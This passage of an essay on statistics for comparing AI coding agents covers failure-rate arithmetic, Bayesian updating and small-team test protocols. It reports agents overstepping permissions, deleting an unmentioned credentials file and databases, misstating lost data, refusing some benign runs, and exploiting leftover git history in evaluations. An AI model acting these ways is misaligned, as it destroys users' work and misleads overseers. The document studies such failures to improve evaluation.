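The result depends on the developer's initial suspicion. If that is 1%, the same failure raises it to only about 12%. The result also assumes that the failure is evidence about the model. If a script had put the wrong password in a configuration file and any agent would have deleted the same data, D and S would be about equal, and the developer should repair the setup and keep the model.

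Reading about someone else's severe failure is much weaker evidence than seeing one in your own tasks. Even if a model has only a 0.1% chance of failing severely on each task, the chance of at least one severe failure is over 99.99% once users have given it 10,000 tasks. A single headline is therefore almost as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. The calculation for a developer's own 20 tasks doesn't justify abandoning a widely used model because of one news story.

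### Evidence that could separate bias from inference

Both explanations predict that a developer will trust a model less after it deletes a database, so seeing that happen doesn't favour either of them. Researchers could separate them by varying what developers know about the failure:

- **Who made the mistake.** Developers could read the same log with the agent's actions attributed to a human contractor, one AI model or another. If they start with similar expectations of all three but lose more trust in the AI models, that points to algorithm aversion.
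- **How many runs went well.** Some developers could learn that the failure came in the model's first 20 tasks, and others that it came in its first 10,000. People who reason from the evidence should react much less in the second case.
- **Whether a backup existed.** A deletion says as much about the model when a backup exists as when it doesn't. Developers who expect more future deletions only when the data was lost for good are letting luck affect their judgement of the model.

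Researchers could also ask developers to estimate the failure rate before and after the incident and compare the change with what Bayes' rule would predict. A rise from 0.3% to 1% could be reasonable after one failure in 20 tasks, but a rise to 50% would be very hard to defend.

The published accounts by or about Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane give only limited evidence of how the failures affected trust, and none mentions a move to another model. Lemkin resumed work with Replit soon after the deletion, though he concluded that the service wasn't ready for commercial use by people who can't code. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim about the lost data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model. Grigorev said he didn't blame Claude and didn't want to give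 up the time it saved him.

These reactions look more like attempts to find the cause than a general loss of faith in AI. But people who publish a detailed account of a severe failure they experienced may be unusually interested in its cause, and someone who just cancelled their subscription would have had little reason to write one.

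## How much a small comparison can show

Developers who run their own tests know how many tasks each model attempted, which they can't learn from incident reports. This lets them estimate failure rates, but only very roughly for rare failures. Thirty tasks may be enough to show that one model solves far more of them than another, but are far too few to show that it destroys less data.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

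Suppose a model fails severely on 1% of tasks and failures on different tasks are independent. The chance that it gets through 30 tasks without a severe failure is 0.99^30, or about 74%. A developer who tests it on 30 tasks therefore has only about a 26% chance of seeing at least one severe failure.

If all 30 tasks go well, the failure rate could still be high. A model with rate p gets through 30 tasks with probability (1 − p)^30. By convention, statisticians rule out only those rates that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^30 equal to 0.05 gives

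p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

A model that does serious damage in nearly one task out of ten would still pass this test one time in twenty. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a shortcut to surgeons who had not yet had a serious complication with a procedure. After n safe operations, they should assume the risk could still be as high as 3/n.

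If a model fails on 1% of tasks, the developer needs 299 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The chance of seeing none in n tasks is 0.99^n, which falls to 0.05 at n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1.

| Tasks | Chance of seeing a 1% failure | Chance of seeing a 0.5% failure | Highest rate still possible if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 10% | 13.9% |
| 30 | 26% | 14% | 9.5% |
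| 50 | 39% | 22% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 95% | 78% | 1.0% |

Comparing two models takes many more tasks, because both measured rates are uncertain. Suppose one model fails severely in 1% of tasks and the other in 2%, and each attempts n tasks:

1. The variance of a measured rate is p(1 − p)/n. The variance of the gap between the two rates is therefore (0.0099 + 0.0196)/n, or 0.0295/n, and its standard error is the square root of that.
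2. The gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
3. For 80% of such tests to reach that level (a "power" of 80%), the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in all.
4. The true gap is 0.01, so 0.01 = 2.8 × √(0.0295/n), and n is about 2,300 tasks per model.

It would take about 2,900 tasks per model to tell apart models A and B in the earlier example, which fail severely in 0.5% and 0.1% of tasks. By the same formula, about 60 tasks per model are enough to tell a success rate of 70% from one of 90%. Smaller differences in ordinary quality are also hard to detect. Liu and Han calculate that a 12-point gap would be detected only about half the time with 45 tasks, and that detecting a 5-point gap 80% of the time would take 445 tasks.

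Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 30 clean tasks lower the odds of the higher rate by only 14%. It takes 138 clean tasks to halve those odds and 458 to cut them to a tenth. One failure in 520 tasks is also evidence for the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time would fail about five times on average.

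All these figures assume independent tasks, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that trials that share a setup or operator can resemble one another.

### Fifteen trials of one task

In August 2026, the IT software company Lansweeper compared three OpenAI models with three Anthropic models, running each five times. Lansweeper's *Codex vs Claude* describes a small project whose documentation conflicted with its working code about how a notification should sound. The agent had to correct the documentation without changing the code. Lansweeper scored each run out of ten and paired the OpenAI and Anthropic runs into 15 trials. Codex won 12, Claude won two and one was a tie.

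A sign test gives the chance of a result at least this lopsided if neither side is better. It drops the tie and treats each of the other 14 trials as a coin toss, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 equally likely sequences. Claude wins no trials in one of these sequences, exactly one trial in 14 and exactly two in 91. That makes 106 sequences at least as good for Codex as the real result, or 0.65% of the total. The test doubles this figure because an equally lopsided win for Claude would have been just as surprising, which gives p ≈ 0.013.

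Codex's lead on this task is therefore unlikely to be luck. The exact p-value is less certain, because all the runs were of the same task and the pairing seems to have been arbitrary. If Lansweeper gave only whole points, GPT-5.6 Terra's average of 9.8 means it scored four 10s and a 9, so Claude Sonnet 5's one win over Terra must have been a 10 against the 9. If that Sonnet run had been paired with any other Terra run, the two would have tied, and p would probably have been about 0.003.

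The bigger problem is that a developer who wants to know how Codex does on other tasks has only one task to go on. Five more runs of each model would make the result on that task more certain but wouldn't add a second task. Lansweeper concluded that Codex followed instructions more closely and strayed less from the task. But while helping to review the article, Codex repeatedly ignored editorial instructions and rewrote passages that nobody had asked it to touch. Lansweeper reports this too and calls the result a snapshot.

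Claude was the only model that changed the working code or went beyond the request in any of its runs. That may be the most useful finding for someone worried about severe failures, though this project contained nothing valuable to damage.

### A bug chosen after the first results

In July 2026, Latitude, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, tested five models on 18 small bug-fixing tasks, with 82 runs per model. When the models could run the project's tests, every run they attempted succeeded, although Claude Fable 5 refused 29 of its 82 runs.

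None of the benchmark's 2,204 tool calls was malformed, named the wrong tool or gave a bad path. By the 3/n rule, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.14% per call. At that rate, an agent making 160 calls per run would make at least one error in about a fifth of its runs. Latitude's tasks were also easy for tool use, with four tools and libraries of 25 to 250 lines.

Latitude then hid the tests for the six hardest tasks and ran each task three times per model. The only bug that caused failures let a function run twice when it should have run once, and the fix took one line. Latitude reran this task until each model had 13 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna solved it every time, Claude Sonnet 5 five times, Fable 5 four times and Claude Opus 4.8 three times. If the two companies' models were equally good at fixing this bug, the chance of such an uneven split would be 0.000000003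 (Fisher's exact test).

Picking a task because of its results and then counting those results as evidence exaggerates the difference. The run totals add up only if the 13 attempts include the three that drew attention to the bug. But Latitude chose the bug while testing older OpenAI models, before GPT-5.6 came out, so the problem affects only the first nine Claude runs. Even if all nine failed, leaving them out means Claude's models solved 12 of the remaining 30, and p is still below one in a million, so the difference on this bug is real.

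The choice does distort how important the bug looks. The GPT-5.6 models lead Claude's by 69 percentage points on the bug, but by only about 12 points on average across all six tasks with hidden tests. When the models could run the tests, the lead disappears. Latitude says it had to engineer such a case. Three runs may also have been too few to find other differences, since a model that fails a task 20% of the time will pass all three runs about half the time.

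Latitude has a commercial interest in monitoring, not in which model wins. It uses its own product throughout the article and advises readers to connect their agents to an observability platform, so its advice deserves more suspicion than its ranking. Fable 5 built and ran the harness it was tested in, and Claude-based agents wrote the tasks. Any resulting bias would probably have favoured Claude, which did worse. Latitude published the code, tasks and results, so others can check them.

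### Other explanations for a difference

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents did something outside their permission during harmless tasks, such as deleting a file that nobody had mentioned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing, and in up to 27.7% in more permissive harnesses. The difference between the 18 and 22 tasks that Sonnet solved in Fullscript's two harnesses looks small by comparison. Models also differed by as much as 15.9 percentage points within a single harness, so the choice of model still matters.

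A harness can also make a model look steadier than it is. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models in three harnesses and found the same ranking in each. The best of three runs barely changed with the harness, but the average changed more, especially for Kimi K2.7 Code. A developer who tried that model in only one harness could easily attribute the harness's effect on stability to the model.

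Small details of the setup can also affect the results. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) reports that agents working in folders with names like `test` or `poc` (for "proof of concept") tended to skip authentication and simplify error handling. A team that runs its comparison in a folder called `model-test` might record a security fault that would never occur in its real work. Lansweeper had to throw out one set of runs with credible-looking outputs because a leftover setting made jobs labelled "subscription" use the paid API.

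A product can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, accidentally discarded the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and told the model to keep its messages short. It had fixed all three by 20 April. Someone who tested Claude Code in February and a rival in early April would have compared the rival with an outdated version of Claude Code. Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, so a small team has little chance of noticing such a change.

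*Bias in the Loop* (2026) lists several biases in AI models that grade code, including a preference for longer answers and sensitivity to answer order. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found gaps of 8% to 24% between leading models' overall accuracy as judges and a measure that takes order into account. Teams can have the judge grade each pair in both orders and discard verdicts that change with the order.

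Judges may also favour models from their own family, but this is hard to measure because raw score differences can mix bias with real differences in quality (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026). If a Claude judge prefers Claude's code, the code may simply be better. A judge can also miss a mistake because it has the same gap in knowledge as the model that made it. For this reason, Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026) recommends spelling out what passes and fails, then testing the judge on five to ten outputs a person has already graded.

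Files left by one run can change the results of later runs. Endoh's *ai-coding-lang-bench* compared how well Claude Code works in different programming languages. One of its tests looked for the finished program in the wrong place, so the Rust programs failed. The first agent to work in Go then put a link there to its own program, and from then on the test ran that Go program, whichever language an agent had used. Rust looked harder than the other languages because its runs came before the link existed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by reading the git history left by earlier attempts. Each run should therefore start from a fresh copy of the tests as well as the project.

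### A protocol for a small team

A team comparing two models can avoid many of these problems without a large budget:

1. Before any model runs, write down the severity scale, the number of runs and the rule for choosing a model.
2. Collect ten ordinary tasks from the team's own work and write ten that tempt the agent to do damage.
3. Run each task five times per model in a sandbox, alternating between the models so that a slow server or a change during the day affects both.
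4. Record the model, harness version, settings and operating system for every run.
5. Score the outputs blind, then search the logs for near misses.
6. Keep the results and add to them every month.

This makes 200 runs. Latitude's 410 runs cost about $32, but realistic tasks on a large codebase would cost far more.

Deliberately risky tasks are the best way to see more severe failures in a small comparison. In one task from Qu and colleagues, the user asks for a folder to be tidied. It contains some rubbish and `.env.old`, the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents tested deleted that file. Claude Code overstepped 17.1% of the time on one set of such tasks. At that rate, 16 independent tasks would give a 95% chance of seeing it overstep at least once, compared with 299 tasks for a failure that happens 1% of the time.

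When Qu and colleagues stated in the prompt what the agent was allowed to do, the rate on the same tasks fell from 17.1% to zero. A team that lists what is off limits in its test prompts may therefore find no difference between models that behave very differently without such a list. Stating the limits is still a good idea in real work. Tasks that every model fails or every model passes also don't help a team choose between them.

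But a team can't use risky tasks to estimate the rate of severe failure in everyday work, because nobody knows how often everyday work contains similar risks. The model that is safer on these tasks is probably safer elsewhere, but it might be worse in situations the team didn't think of.

Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck on the result. In Lansweeper's test, one setup scored 10 in all three runs of an early sample, but its scores ranged from 8 to 10 over five runs. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu tested "caveman mode", a setting that makes an agent write tersely to save money. After two runs of one task, the average cost was $12.45 with the setting and $40.38 without it. After 50 runs, the averages were $17.97 and $24.21, so most of the apparent saving was luck.

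Microsoft considers five runs enough for most decisions. That is reasonable when one model succeeds five times and the other once, but a model that passes all five runs could still have a failure rate of up to 45% on that task. Repeated runs also can't replace a variety of tasks. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, five runs count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent tasks. The 100 runs per model in this protocol would then count as about 33 independent tasks, and a model with no failures could still have a failure rate of up to about 9%, instead of 3%.

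Setting the severity scale before testing makes it harder for a team to excuse a favourite model after it fails. The levels could be based on whether the damage can be repaired and, if so, whether that takes under an hour, under a day, or longer. If the team changes the scale later, it should regrade the old outputs before comparing them with new ones.

The plan should also state when testing stops, because people who keep adding runs until one model is ahead will often find a "winner" by chance. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that lets researchers stop as soon as the result is clear, without raising the risk of error, and that needs up to 32% fewer trials. Neither a severity scale nor a stopping rule helps with faults nobody notices. The team also still has to decide how many smaller failures, such as losing an afternoon's work, are as bad as losing a database.

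Near misses are common enough to count in a small test. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. In up to 53% of system tasks, they altered the environment, for example by installing packages or switching to another version of the code. Scores based only on task completion don't count these actions. If one model oversteps in 20% of tasks and another in 5%, testing each on about 75 tasks will usually show the difference.

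The link between such oversteps and disasters is still a guess. Recording the type of each overstep helps a little, since deleting a file without permission is closer to a disaster than creating a file.

**Pooling results over months** is the only one of these remedies that can provide the thousands of tasks needed to compare rare failures. At 30 test tasks a month, a team needs ten months to reach 299, and the model will probably have changed by then. Ordinary work provides tasks much faster. Five developers who each give an agent ten tasks a day reach 299 tasks in six working days and 2,300 for each of two models in about 18 weeks.

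Results from ordinary work are comparable only if the developers don't choose the model for each task, since they would probably give the riskiest jobs to the one they trust. They can toss a coin instead, at least for jobs where either model would be acceptable. They also have to count the tasks where nothing went wrong, and keep the results for each version of the model and harness separate. But either product could change several times in 18 weeks. Combining the results assumes that all versions fail equally often, while keeping them separate may leave too few tasks for each. And unlike a sandbox test, this method finds severe failures only after they have happened in real work.
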